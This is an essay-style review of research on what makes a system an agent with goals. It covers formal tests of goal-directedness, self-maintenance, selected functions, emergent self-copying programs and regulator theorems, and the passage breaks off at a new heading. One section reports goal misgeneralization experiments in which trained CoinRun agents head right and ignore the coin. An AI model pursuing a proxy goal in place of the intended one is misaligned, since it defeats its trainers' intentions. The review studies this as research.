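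The tape recorder fails this test unless its output is also the best one given the beliefs attributed to it. Any creature that acts less than perfectly also fails, and that includes every animal. A lookup table that takes the same actions as an ideal planner passes, because each row corresponds to a history and each history corresponds to a belief.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask how much such a test can exclude if it uses only behaviour and the observer may choose both the beliefs and the goal. They combine the beliefs and goal in a teleo-environment, an imaginary world that responds to the system's actions and registers whether the system has succeeded. The system can't see this success signal. A policy is optimal if it gives the best chance of succeeding at least once.

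This definition of success changes how a system should update its beliefs. Suppose its first move succeeds 90 per cent of the time and leads to world X, and otherwise leads to world Y. Only action A brings success in X and only action B in Y, but the system can't tell which world it is in. It is probably in X, but if so it has already succeeded and its next action doesn't matter. It should therefore take action B, as though it were certain to be in Y. In general, the system should update both on what it observes and on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded, even when it probably has. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering.

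Their main result is that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy in some teleo-environment, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by their behaviour. One way to construct such an environment is to make success permanently impossible after any departure from the policy. Even Levine's miswired thermostat, which chills a cold room further, behaves optimally if it believes that any failure to send the heating signal in a cold room would rule out success for ever.

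McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would explain a thermostat this way, and that their framework cannot rank one attribution above another. They suspect that the solution lies in limits on memory and other resources, which can change what counts as optimal. For example, suppose a driver must turn off at the second of two identical junctions to get home, but can't remember whether he has passed the first. Always turning and never turning both fail, but tossing a coin at each junction gets him home a quarter of the time. Under such limits, the best behaviour may be random, and it may no longer correspond to beliefs that update consistently.

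The same behaviour fits several goals. A mouse that runs left, towards the cheese, may want the cheese and know where it is. It may also hate cheese and believe that the cheese is on the right. Or it may hate cheese, know where it is, and be so irrational that it always does the opposite of what it wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied this last kind of ambiguity, between what an agent wants and how well it pursues it, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They showed that choosing the simplest explanation does not resolve the ambiguity, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any could be, such as a perfectly rational agent that values exactly the actions it takes, or a perfectly irrational one that values their opposites. A believable account of a human being, with real preferences and particular biases, is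 likely to be more complicated.

Wentworth replied to such doubts that one can look inside the system. This helps if one finds a part that scores the options and another that picks the highest score, since the mouse that always does the opposite would pick the lowest. But the counter shows that looking inside will not always be enough.

### How much a goal helps to predict

One way to rule out absurd goals is to restrict what a goal may be about. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this with maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

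The assumption "it pursues this goal" has to yield definite predictions, even for a system that is not very good at it. So for every possible level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a series of models that runs from random to perfect behaviour and assumes as little else as possible. They then use whichever model in the series best fits the behaviour. For a single decision with *n* options, the score is

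MEG = average of log p(action according to the model) − log(1/n).

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model also gives an 80 per cent chance of running towards the cheese, and the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing scores ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always ran to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that ran at random would score zero.

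A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69 for the goal of getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity, and MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for anything that does worse than chance. Easy goals score lower than hard ones, because doing well at them is weaker evidence of trying. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target in a simulated world of 40 squares from one square to a wider region, an optimal policy scored lower for its actual goal. But it still scored highly for the narrower goal of reaching the nearest squares in the region, because it always went to those.

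The measure excludes the miswired thermostat's absurd goal as long as goals may refer only to the state of the world. If they may also refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. The observer still has to choose the variables. Someone who measures a mouse's interest in cheese will miss its interest in warmth, so MacDermott and colleagues do not treat a low score as evidence that a system has no goal.

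The score of the ball in the bowl also depends on that choice. An observer could count the direction in which the ball rolls, left or right, as its decision, and its height as the target. The ball then gets the full 0.69 for each move, the same as a thermostat that always switches correctly, because it always rolls towards the bottom. The score measures how well a goal predicts the ball's movements. It does not measure whether the ball moves because of where it will end up.

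### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a goal belongs to a system by asking whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock may block a pipe perfectly, but it won't adjust if the pipe gets wider. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit will change them if it learns that its customers have become more careful with money.

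The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three icy squares. It chooses left or right, but 25 per cent of the time it slips and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. If it chooses left, the probability is 30 per cent. If an experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, choosing left becomes better, and a mouse that has had enough trials to notice will switch.

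Further interventions show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse should stop responding to how slippery the ice is, because its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If nothing the mouse does has any effect, it should stop responding to any of the experimenter's changes. Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into an algorithm that uses experimental results to label the decisions and goals in a causal graph. They prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions, including that any agents present always respond in the best possible way.

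The last of these checks also seems to exclude the ball, because the pull on it doesn't depend on what the pull would achieve. If someone reshapes the bowl, the ball rolls in a new direction, as though it had adapted. But if someone clamps the ball in place, the pull still points towards the new lowest spot, even though it can no longer change the ball's height.

The thermostat fails too, because it keeps calling for heat after someone replaces the heater with a cooler. Kenton and colleagues add that its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by trial and error, because the training process adapts but the frozen policy does not. As with Wentworth's test, a single bacterium would fail, though its evolving lineage might pass. A lookup table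 passes if its rows cover enough experience to reveal the change, since it then changes its behaviour whenever a learning planner would.

It can be hard to run the test fairly. An experimenter can tell a person that the consequences of an action have changed, but a mouse has to find out over repeated trials. A mouse that doesn't adapt may lack the goal, or it may not have noticed the change. The test still improves on the behavioural measures, because an absurd goal that fits all of a system's past behaviour will often give the wrong prediction when the effects of its actions change. MacDermott and colleagues themselves suggest that interventions could separate true goals from spurious ones in this way.

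### Whether agency is relative to a frame

On this account, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on whether one includes its designer in the system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about every system. They examine the properties that other researchers have called essential to agency and conclude that each can be measured only relative to a frame of reference.

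Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, uses the slime mould to show how differently observers can describe the same system. A slime mould is a single cell that can find the shortest route through a maze to food. A control theorist describes it as a network of tubes, each of which corrects its own deviation from a set value. A developmental biologist sees many competent parts pursuing a shared goal, a computer scientist sees an optimisation procedure, and a cognitive scientist, finding no memory or representation of a goal, may deny that it is an agent. Hallgren concludes that these descriptions compress the mould's behaviour for different purposes and are not discoveries of inherent properties. That conclusion may be premature, because by Hallgren's own account the descriptions lead to different predictions. The cognitive scientist expects the mould to learn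 nothing in one maze that would help it in another, which an experiment can test.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it would stop agency from being an objective feature of a system. They also distrust behaviour, since quite different mechanisms can produce the same actions. They propose to look at how a system processes information, and sort systems into three classes:

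- **Class I** systems react to the present input and have no memory.
- **Class II** systems have a memory, but combine it with new inputs by a rule that never changes.
- **Class III** systems change the rule itself in response to their own past outputs.

They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. They simulated an example of each class and plotted its output against its input as the input rose and fell. A simple thermostat kept switching between two fixed responses. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, traced the same loop repeatedly because its response depended on its recent past. A memristor that also adjusted its own sensitivity traced a loop that drifted.

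These differences are measurable, but the classes depend on the observer more than they seem to. One can always redescribe a changing rule as a fixed rule with more memory, by counting the rule's current setting as part of the system's state. In *E. coli*, the methyl groups that CheA's activity adjusts fit either description. The same chemistry puts the bacterium in Class III, where it might be an agent, if we count the methyl groups as part of the rule, but in Class II, where it can't be, if we count them as memory. Kagan and colleagues run into a similar difficulty when they list on/off thermostats as examples of Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, as examples of Class II.

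Once an observer has chosen the variables, the candidate goals and a standard of rationality, the system determines the result, so frame-dependence need not make agency a matter of opinion. An observer cannot decide that the mouse on the ice will ignore a change in the cheese's position, or that the counter will go down when it receives a plus. A rainbow also appears in a different place to each viewer, and optics predicts where each will see it. Agency has no equivalent rule for converting the goals one observer finds into those another would find. Without such a rule, one could look for a frame that the system sets for itself, perhaps through what it needs to survive.

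## Where goals come from: self-maintenance and selection

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C because someone set its dial, but a bacterium swims towards sugar without anyone having given it that goal. There are two main explanations of why some goals are a system's own. One is that the system must work to keep existing, so some outcomes are good or bad for it regardless of any observer. The other is that its parts are there because of what similar parts did for its ancestors.

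### Acting on one's own behalf

In a statement published by Edge, the biologist Stuart Kauffman observed that physics contains only happenings, yet we say a bacterium swimming up a glucose gradient is doing something. He asked what a physical system must be like "to be able to act on its own behalf". He proposed that such a system, which he called an autonomous agent, must replicate and carry out a thermodynamic work cycle. He was sure the question mattered but was not sure his answer was right.

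A work cycle uses a flow of energy to do work, then returns the machinery to its starting position so the cycle can repeat. In a steam engine, hot steam expands, pushes a piston and escapes, and the piston moves back. The steam pushes the piston only because the cylinder walls stop it from expanding in other directions, and someone had to make that cylinder. A cell makes its own equivalent of the cylinder, using some of the energy from its food to build the membranes and enzymes that channel energy into work.

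A ball in a bowl meets neither of Kauffman's conditions, and thermostats don't replicate. The bacterium meets both conditions. But requiring every individual to replicate seems too strict. A mule can't have offspring, yet it looks for food just as a horse does. Food matters to the mule because its body needs constant rebuilding, so the work that keeps a system going may be the more important condition.

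### A chemical system that can fail

The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran takes this view. He and his colleagues proposed the 2009 criteria for agency: individuality, being the source of one's actions, and normativity. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, argues that even a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell, could meet all three conditions. His example runs on three reactions:

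A → B + W, B → C + M, C + F → 2A.

F is a food molecule from outside, W is waste, M is a membrane molecule, and A, B and C are the chemicals that keep the cycle going. Added together, the reactions turn one A and one F into two A's, one W and one M. So each round doubles the supply of A, as long as there is food and nothing breaks down. The membrane molecules assemble themselves into a bag around the reactions, which makes the protocell an individual.

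The protocell's norms come from the rates at which its processes must run for it to persist. B has to produce membrane molecules fast enough to replace those that decay, or the membrane falls apart. The membrane has to let food in fast enough to keep the cycle going, but slowly enough that the protocell doesn't burst. The protocell also influences its exchanges with the outside, because its membrane controls what enters and leaves. A cell that swims towards food is a clearer case of action. But starting inside the system isn't enough to make a movement an action, since an epileptic seizure starts inside a person and isn't something the person does.

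One might object that a "right" rate is just a rate at which the system happens to persist. A planet also needs a certain speed to stay in its orbit, and nobody thinks it ought to maintain it. Barandiaran distinguishes the two cases on the grounds that a protocell falls apart when its reactions stop, while planets and rocks hold together without doing anything.

A tornado also needs a constant flow of energy, but it can't keep itself going when the weather changes. Its molecules all contribute in much the same way, while A, B, C and M each do something different for the protocell. Barandiaran doesn't think the line between the two cases is sharp, and he places large thunderstorms and chemical spots like the ones Pearson simulated somewhere in the middle.

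### Whether a flame has a goal

A candle flame is a difficult case for this account because it helps to maintain itself. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and the rising hot gas draws in fresh air. If helping to maintain itself were enough for having a goal, the flame would have the goal of burning.

*A Matter of Time* argues that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour, but that the norms behind their persistence have different origins. It calls a system autonomous only if the system regenerates the constraints that keep it going. A candle flame isn't autonomous in this sense, because it depends on a wick to bring it wax, and it slowly burns up the wick rather than making more of it.

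A forest fire is harder to exclude. It dries out the trees ahead of it, creates winds that feed it, and throws off sparks that start new fires. But it doesn't respond to its own condition. It doesn't dry the trees faster when it is running out of fuel, whereas a bacterium adjusts its behaviour to what it needs. Excluding the fire for this reason relies on sensing and correction as well as self-maintenance. Self-maintenance then explains why some corrections matter to the system that makes them, but it doesn't replace the account of how a system steers.

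### Information that keeps a system going

If a system has something at stake, some of its information about the world should help it continue to exist. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) measure this effect by scrambling the correlations between a system and its surroundings, letting time pass, and seeing how much worse the system maintains itself.

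Rocks swapped between fields are just as intact a year later. A hurricane moved to another patch of warm ocean under cool air is much the same after an hour. But birds that have hidden food and remember where are more likely to starve if they are moved to different forests.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert define a system's viability as minus the entropy of its state, *S*, at the end of the period. Entropy is high when the system could be in many different states. Only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium (one estimate is about one in 2 to the power of 46 million), so a bacterium with high entropy is almost certainly dead. The value of the information is the viability lost by scrambling it:

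ΔV = S(after scrambling) − S(without scrambling).

Suppose a bird has hidden its winter food in one of two equally likely trees and remembers which. If it finds the food, it ends the winter in a single state, alive. If it doesn't, it dies and decays into any of 1,024 equally likely states. (A real bird has far more states of both kinds.) With its memory intact, the bird always finds the food, so the final entropy is zero. With its memory scrambled, it goes to the right tree half the time, so its probability of being alive is ½ and its probability of being in each decayed state is 1/2,048. The final entropy is then ½ × 1 + ½ × 11, or 6 bits. The one bit the bird remembers about the forest therefore increases its viability by 6 bits.

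Suppose the bird also remembers 1,000 bits about the pattern of lichen on a rock, which has no effect on its survival. Scrambling all 1,001 bits of its information about its surroundings still lowers its viability by 6 bits, so this test doesn't show which memories matter. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore scramble only part of the information. They sort the possible surroundings into groups and let the system's state depend only on the group. Grouping the forests by which tree holds the food preserves 1 bit and leaves viability unchanged, while any grouping that doesn't preserve this information lowers viability. So only the bit about the food's location is meaningful.

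The test for the bacterium is slightly different, because the cell gathers information as it swims. The test would scramble the information that reaches the cell at each step. A trace left by recent sugar has meaning for the cell to the extent that the cell would do worse without it. A mutant that sensed food and swam away from it would score below zero, because it would do better if it sensed nothing.

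An ordinary thermostat scores about zero because it lasts just as long whether or not its reading matches the room's temperature. The score might rise if the system included the house's water pipes, which can freeze and burst. The score therefore depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, as well as on the time period and the range of starting conditions. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that searching for the choices that give the highest scores might identify agents automatically.

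The scientist also chooses the measure of viability, which is awkward for a theory of goals that belong to the system itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that their measure applies to every physical system, and that continuing to exist is a precondition for almost any other goal. They also admit that keeping entropy low is not the same as keeping one's identity, since a person who turned into a rhinoceros with equally low entropy would lose no viability by their measure.

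### Machines with nothing to lose, and bees that lose everything

On this account, most machines pursue goals that are not their own. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, calls the goals of thermostats and guided missiles derivative because they come from a design. Soto, in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, concludes that the agency machines seem to show is really that of the people who made them. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes energy and maintenance as things a self-driving car needs to pursue its goals, but not as goals in themselves. For a bacterium, by contrast, getting energy is itself a goal, and it swims in order to eat.

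A starved cell falls apart, whereas a robot that plugs itself in when its battery runs low can sit with a flat battery for years and work again once someone charges it. A lookup table and a planner in identical robot bodies would both fail the self-maintenance test for this reason. This is a fact about how people build robots today, and someone could build a machine that had to keep repairing itself to survive. *OpenLife* (2026) already uses acting for one's own continued existence as the standard of lifelike autonomy for agents based on language models.

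Living things raise the opposite problem, since some of their behaviour shortens their lives. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. Fulda describes neutrophils, white blood cells that chase bacteria much as an amoeba chases its prey, but to protect the body they belong to. Even if the colony or the body is the system maintaining itself, we still have to explain why the bee acts on the colony's goal. The usual explanation is that workers are related to the queen's offspring, so bees that defended their colonies helped to pass on the genes for that behaviour.

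### What a part is for

In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright used this kind of explanation to define functions. On his definition, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X being there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the heart's function and thumping isn't.

Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample to the view that a part's function is whatever effect explains why the part is there. A hose leaks poisonous gas, which knocks out the scientist who was about to repair it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, yet releasing gas is not its function. Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory avoids this problem by requiring a history of copying. Roughly, a part's function is whatever its ancestors did that helps explain why they kept being copied. The leak has no function under this theory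 because it has no ancestors.

This account can explain mistakes. A frog snaps at small black spots because the ones its ancestors snapped at were usually flies. If it snaps at a lead pellet, its nerves and tongue may work as usual, but the snap is a mistake because it doesn't catch food as its ancestors' snaps did.

Selection can arrange such parts without having a goal. It needs variation, inheritance and a difference in how many offspring the variants leave. Suppose one bacterium in a million has a heritable mutation that makes it slightly better at following sugar, and that bacteria with the mutation leave 1 per cent more offspring per generation. The ratio of mutants to the rest then grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. After about 1,400 generations, or two months at one division an hour, half the bacteria carry the mutation. The better circuit becomes common because cells that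 have it divide more often, and no step in the process compares designs or predicts where a cell will end up.

### Programs that nobody wrote

Selection of this kind can't begin until something makes copies of itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested whether self-copying programs would arise from random code. They created 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Their programming language had ten instructions, two of which copied a byte from one place to another. Most other byte values did nothing.

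In each round, the computer joined programs into random pairs, ran each pair as a single 128-byte program, then split it back into two. The instructions and data shared the same string, so running a pair could overwrite either half. The researchers set no target and rewarded no program. But a program that happened to copy itself over its partner left two copies, and each could do the same to another partner.

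Self-copying programs took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected these takeovers by compressing the whole collection of programs, because many copies of one string compress very well, unlike random strings, which hardly compress.

They also checked whether the copiers had been there from the start. They stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 rounds, long enough for an existing copier to spread, and found a takeover in only three. Even when they added a copier they had written themselves, it took over in only 22 per cent of these short runs, partly because its partner's code could run first and destroy it. Takeovers still happened in about half of the long runs when there were no random mutations and the schedule of pairings was fixed. But no copiers appeared in SUBLEQ, a single-instruction language in which the shortest copier the researchers could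 write took 60 bytes. None appeared in a modified version that allowed a 25-byte copier either.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. Knierim, Versari and colleagues, who include two researchers from the earlier study, weakened that conclusion in *BFF* (2026). Their test can recognise a single copier before it spreads. The original method, in which programs interact, went through about 5 million programs before the first copier appeared, compared with 29 million for purely random strings. But random strings in which about half the bytes were instructions needed only 450,000, and a further adjustment reduced this to 94,000. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find copiers, but copiers need it to take over.

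So chance can supply the first copier, and copying then explains why there are so many copiers. The experiment still depends on rules that people chose. As *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out, the programs are run by a fixed interpreter, which in this experiment has copying built in.

The copying code in the later programs has a function by Millikan's definition, because copying by earlier programs explains why it is there. But the copier that the researchers show in detail does not steer towards anything. It copies one byte after another, whatever its partner contains, and doesn't check the result. Selection can therefore give a part a function without producing goal-directed behaviour.

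### A copy without a history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, called Swampman, walks off and behaves just as Davidson would have. But Swampman has no ancestors, so on Millikan's account his heart isn't for pumping, and he has no beliefs or intentions. Millikan accepted this result about accidental copies. On the self-maintenance account, Swampman has goals from the moment he appears, because he will die if he stops breathing.

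Suppose the lightning instead produces a bacterium with the same chemistry as an ordinary *E. coli*. It swims up a sugar gradient, and would starve if it didn't. It seems right to say that it is looking for food, even though it has no ancestors, because ancestry can affect a cell's next movement only through the cell's present chemistry. Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid historical definitions partly because they want a theory that also covers protocells and synthetic organisms.

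History still explains why the world is full of cells that swim towards sugar, which their present chemistry does not. Ordinary bacteria arose through selection, while the swamp bacterium arose by luck. Selection is therefore a good explanation of where goal-directed systems come from, but a doubtful definition of what their goals are.

### Selected for coins, heading right

Another difficulty for definitions based on selection is that a system selected for producing one outcome may aim at a different one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a neural network trained to play the video game CoinRun. The character starts on the left, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Training adjusted the network to earn more reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far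 right.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, little more than the 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent mostly picked up coins that were on its way and passed others.

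Langosco and colleagues tested whether the trained network was aiming for the wall next to the coin's usual position by making the wall passable. The character reached it 114 times and kept moving right every time. A separate part of the system, the critic, guides training by estimating how much reward is still to come. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and the coin had no noticeable effect on it. So training had given two parts of the same system different targets, moving right and reaching the wall, instead of the coin.

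This behaviour was goal-directed rather than just clumsy. In a simpler grid world, Langosco and colleagues tested policies using the odds that Orseau and his co-authors had developed for telling agents from devices. A policy that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, the same as one that found the goal wherever it was. For a policy that got lost when its starting point changed, the probability was 0.07.

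Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that if the intended goal and a substitute rarely require different behaviour during training, a policy that pursues the substitute earns nearly as much reward. Training methods that concentrate on the situations where a policy falls furthest short of the best achievable reward made pursuit of the substitute less common, but did not eliminate it.

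The substitute goals are not arbitrary. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes. Some agents learned one target, and others learned two in sequence. Brown and Young then tested which object the agents chose from each of 276 pairs, although training had never required them to choose between two goals.

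Each agent's choices nearly fitted a single ranking. Brown and Young gave every object a score, so that the difference between two scores predicted how often the agent would choose one object over the other. If A scores one point more than B, and B scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B about 73 per cent of the time and A over C about 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 per cent of the other pairs.

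The rankings reflected the agents' whole training history. Agents still valued features of their first target after learning a second. If the two targets shared a feature, such as shape, the agents learned less about the second target's new features, so reversing the order of training could change their final preferences. The reward does not determine which feature an agent will follow. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but in one of the mazes of Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line.

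Training may sometimes work without creating a new aim. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) treats a language model as a mixture of policies and suggests that training may change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies themselves. Similarly, although evolution selects for reproduction, Langosco and colleagues note that people tend to care more about food and love than about maximising the number of their descendants.

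A defender of selected functions can reply that the tendency to move right survived training because it led to coins, so its function is to collect coins. This reply is consistent and explains why missing the coin counts as a failure. But to predict where the character will go next, it is better to assume that it is heading right.

### Must an agent keep itself going?

Researchers writing in 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether self-maintenance is necessary for agency. Barandiaran holds that genuine agents produce and sustain themselves. *A Matter of Time* treats self-maintenance as the basis of goal-directedness in living things, but says that agency also requires a system to change how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures. *E. coli* might qualify, since it prepares for a lack of oxygen when its surroundings get warmer. A protocell probably would not qualify if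 it only lets food leak in and waste leak out.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* separates the question of what starts an action from the question of whether a system makes its own boundary. Barandiaran's conditions combine the two. An action starts within a system if its cause arises there, which requires a boundary, but not one the system made itself. The paper then distinguishes four levels of agency, none of which requires a metabolism: pursuing a goal, switching goals, generating goals, and initiating actions by the agent's own laws.

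Computer scientists often leave out self-maintenance. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines agency as persistent, goal-directed computation that decides how to act with limited resources and partial knowledge of its environment. "Persistent" means keeping memory and context over long periods, which a program can do without having to keep itself alive. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that current AI has no standards of success of its own because people set its goals in advance.

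Some critics doubt that biology needs the concept of agency. *Biological agency* argues that no evidence supports treating organisms' agency as something beyond their mechanisms and natural selection. The philosopher Samir Okasha told Quanta Magazine (2026) that "agency" often seems to be only a fancy synonym for an organism's ability to vary its responses. Fulda suggests a compromise in which we identify agents by their behaviour and use self-producing organisation to explain how matter can behave that way.

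Self-maintenance does not seem necessary for steering. The CoinRun character gains nothing by running through the end wall, and its trainers did not want it to, yet we can correctly predict that it will by assuming that it heads right. But self-maintenance explains why some changes of target are bad for the system itself. Turning a thermostat down to 10 °C leaves it no worse off, whereas a bacterium altered to swim away from sugar may starve.

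## Whether successful control requires a model of the world

A bacterium may be able to find food without knowing much about its surroundings. But biologists often credit *E. coli* with an internal model of the world, as Wentworth noted in the AXRP interview. A world model is information in a system, or recoverable from it, that predicts how the environment responds to actions. For more than fifty years, researchers have tried to prove that anything that controls its surroundings well must have one.

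### What Conant and Ashby proved

The best-known attempt to show that successful control requires a model is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, by the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby (1970). They said they had made model-building compulsory for anyone designing a regulator, a device that keeps outcomes steady despite disturbances. They added that a living brain must learn by forming models of its environment. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant while the bird's path, the wind and the light vary. The hunter's brain is the regulator, and the outcome is whether the shot hits the bird.

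In the good regulator theorem, a system is in some state S, a regulator gives a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The theorem measures success by the entropy of Z, so a regulator does well if the outcomes vary as little as possible, whatever they are. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives the example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350 °F (about 177 °C), which would count as an excellent regulator.

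A system with three equally likely states illustrates the proof. In two of the states, the regulator always brings about outcome A. In the third, it tosses a coin between a response that leads to A and one that leads to B. Outcome A then occurs five times in six, and the entropy of the outcomes is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always gives the response that leads to A, the entropy falls to zero. Whenever a regulator mixes responses to the same state that lead to different outcomes, the entropy can be lowered. Mixing responses that lead to the same outcome does not raise the entropy, but Conant and Ashby called it unnecessarily complex. The simplest of the best regulators therefore gives exactly one response to each state, which makes R a function of S.

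"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves only that the action of the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the system's state, and it calls such a function a model. But a function can give the same value for every input. If a cellar stays at 12 °C in any weather as long as the heater is off, a regulator that always keeps the heater off achieves zero entropy in the temperature without unnecessary complexity. By the paper's definition, that regulator is a model of the weather. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, so a regulator that merely copied the state would count as a model too.

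Conant and Ashby were more persuasive when they distinguished responding to errors from responding to their causes. An ordinary thermostat can't act until the room has cooled, so the temperature always varies somewhat. They considered this method primitive. If cold air blows past a cow, sensors in its skin trigger extra heat before its blood cools, and its brain temperature rises without falling first. To produce the right amount of heat, the cow's response to cold skin has to match the rate at which cold air cools its body. This match is closer to what people usually mean by a model, although a fixed list of responses would also work.

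### Remembering for tasks not yet known

Wentworth considered the original theorem's title and summary misleading, and repaired the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). He first let the regulator see only some evidence about the system's state. Its best response depends only on how probable the evidence makes each possible state. The simplest optimal regulator therefore behaves as though it calculates those probabilities by Bayes's rule, discards the evidence and chooses a response from the probabilities alone. But a regulator can behave this way without doing the calculation. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also allows the outcome to depend partly on chance.

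Wentworth made the regulator rely on its memory so that it would contain a model. It receives some evidence, stores a summary, and only later receives one of many possible tasks. For example, suppose a coin comes up heads either 75 or 25 per cent of the time, and the two kinds of coin are equally likely at first. A gambler sees three tosses, makes a note, and later has to accept or refuse a bet on which kind of coin it is.

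Three tosses can come up in eight sequences, but only the number of heads matters, so the gambler can end up with only four beliefs. The probability that the coin favours heads is 96, 75, 25 or 4 per cent. If every bet will be at even odds, the gambler only needs to note which side came up more often. If the bet could be at any odds, the gambler needs to know which of the four probabilities is right, because for any two of them, some bet is good under one and bad under the other. The shortest note that always allows the best decision therefore has four possible versions, one for each belief.

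Wentworth's general result applies when the regulator makes the best possible decisions, its information arrives in more than one stage, storing information carries a penalty, and the later information can determine which of enough different tasks the regulator faces. The regulator then has to store exactly the Bayesian probabilities, though it may encode them in any way. Unlike the original theorem, this one is about information the regulator stores. But few real systems meet the conditions. *E. coli* stores a trace of past sugar, but later information does not assign it one of many possible tasks, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to store more than its single task requires.

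### A thermostat that remembers the draught

Control engineers have a related result called the internal model principle. Roughly, a controller that completely cancels a type of disturbance must contain something that can generate a matching signal. The simplified thermostat described earlier shows why. In a constant draught, the room stays at 18 °C instead of the 20 °C target, because at 20 °C the error would be zero and the thermostat would supply no heat.

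One solution is to give the thermostat a memory, *m*, which adds to the heat and grows for as long as the room is too cold:

next temperature = T + 0.5(20 − T) + m − 1,

next m = m + 0.1(20 − T).

The −1 represents the draught. The memory stops changing only when the room reaches 20 °C, and the temperature then stays there only if *m* equals 1, the number of degrees the draught removes each minute. If the draught instead rose and fell over 24 hours, the thermostat would need its own 24-hour rhythm to keep the room at exactly 20 °C, because there would be no error to trigger changes in the heat.

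Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, note that biologists have applied the principle to organisms as small as bacteria. In *E. coli*, the number of methyl groups on the receptors resembles *m* because it comes to match the background level of sugar. But calling either quantity a world model seems generous. The thermostat's memory matches one feature of the room, and the thermostat could not use it to predict what would happen if it switched off the heater.

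The general version of the principle relies on four assumptions, which Baltieri and colleagues state separately:

1. An environment produces disturbances, and nothing the controller does affects it.
2. From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays in them.
3. Once it is there, the controller runs by itself, without responding to what it controls.
4. In the long run, the state of the environment fixes the state of everything else.

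The controller's changes then follow a simplified version of the environment's changes. Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to justify. The third excludes any controller that must keep correcting for random noise to stay within a margin of error, as most real controllers must. Baltieri and colleagues also point out that the "model" in the theorem is a mapping that a theorist draws between two systems, and need not be a mechanism inside the controller.

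### Steering without a map

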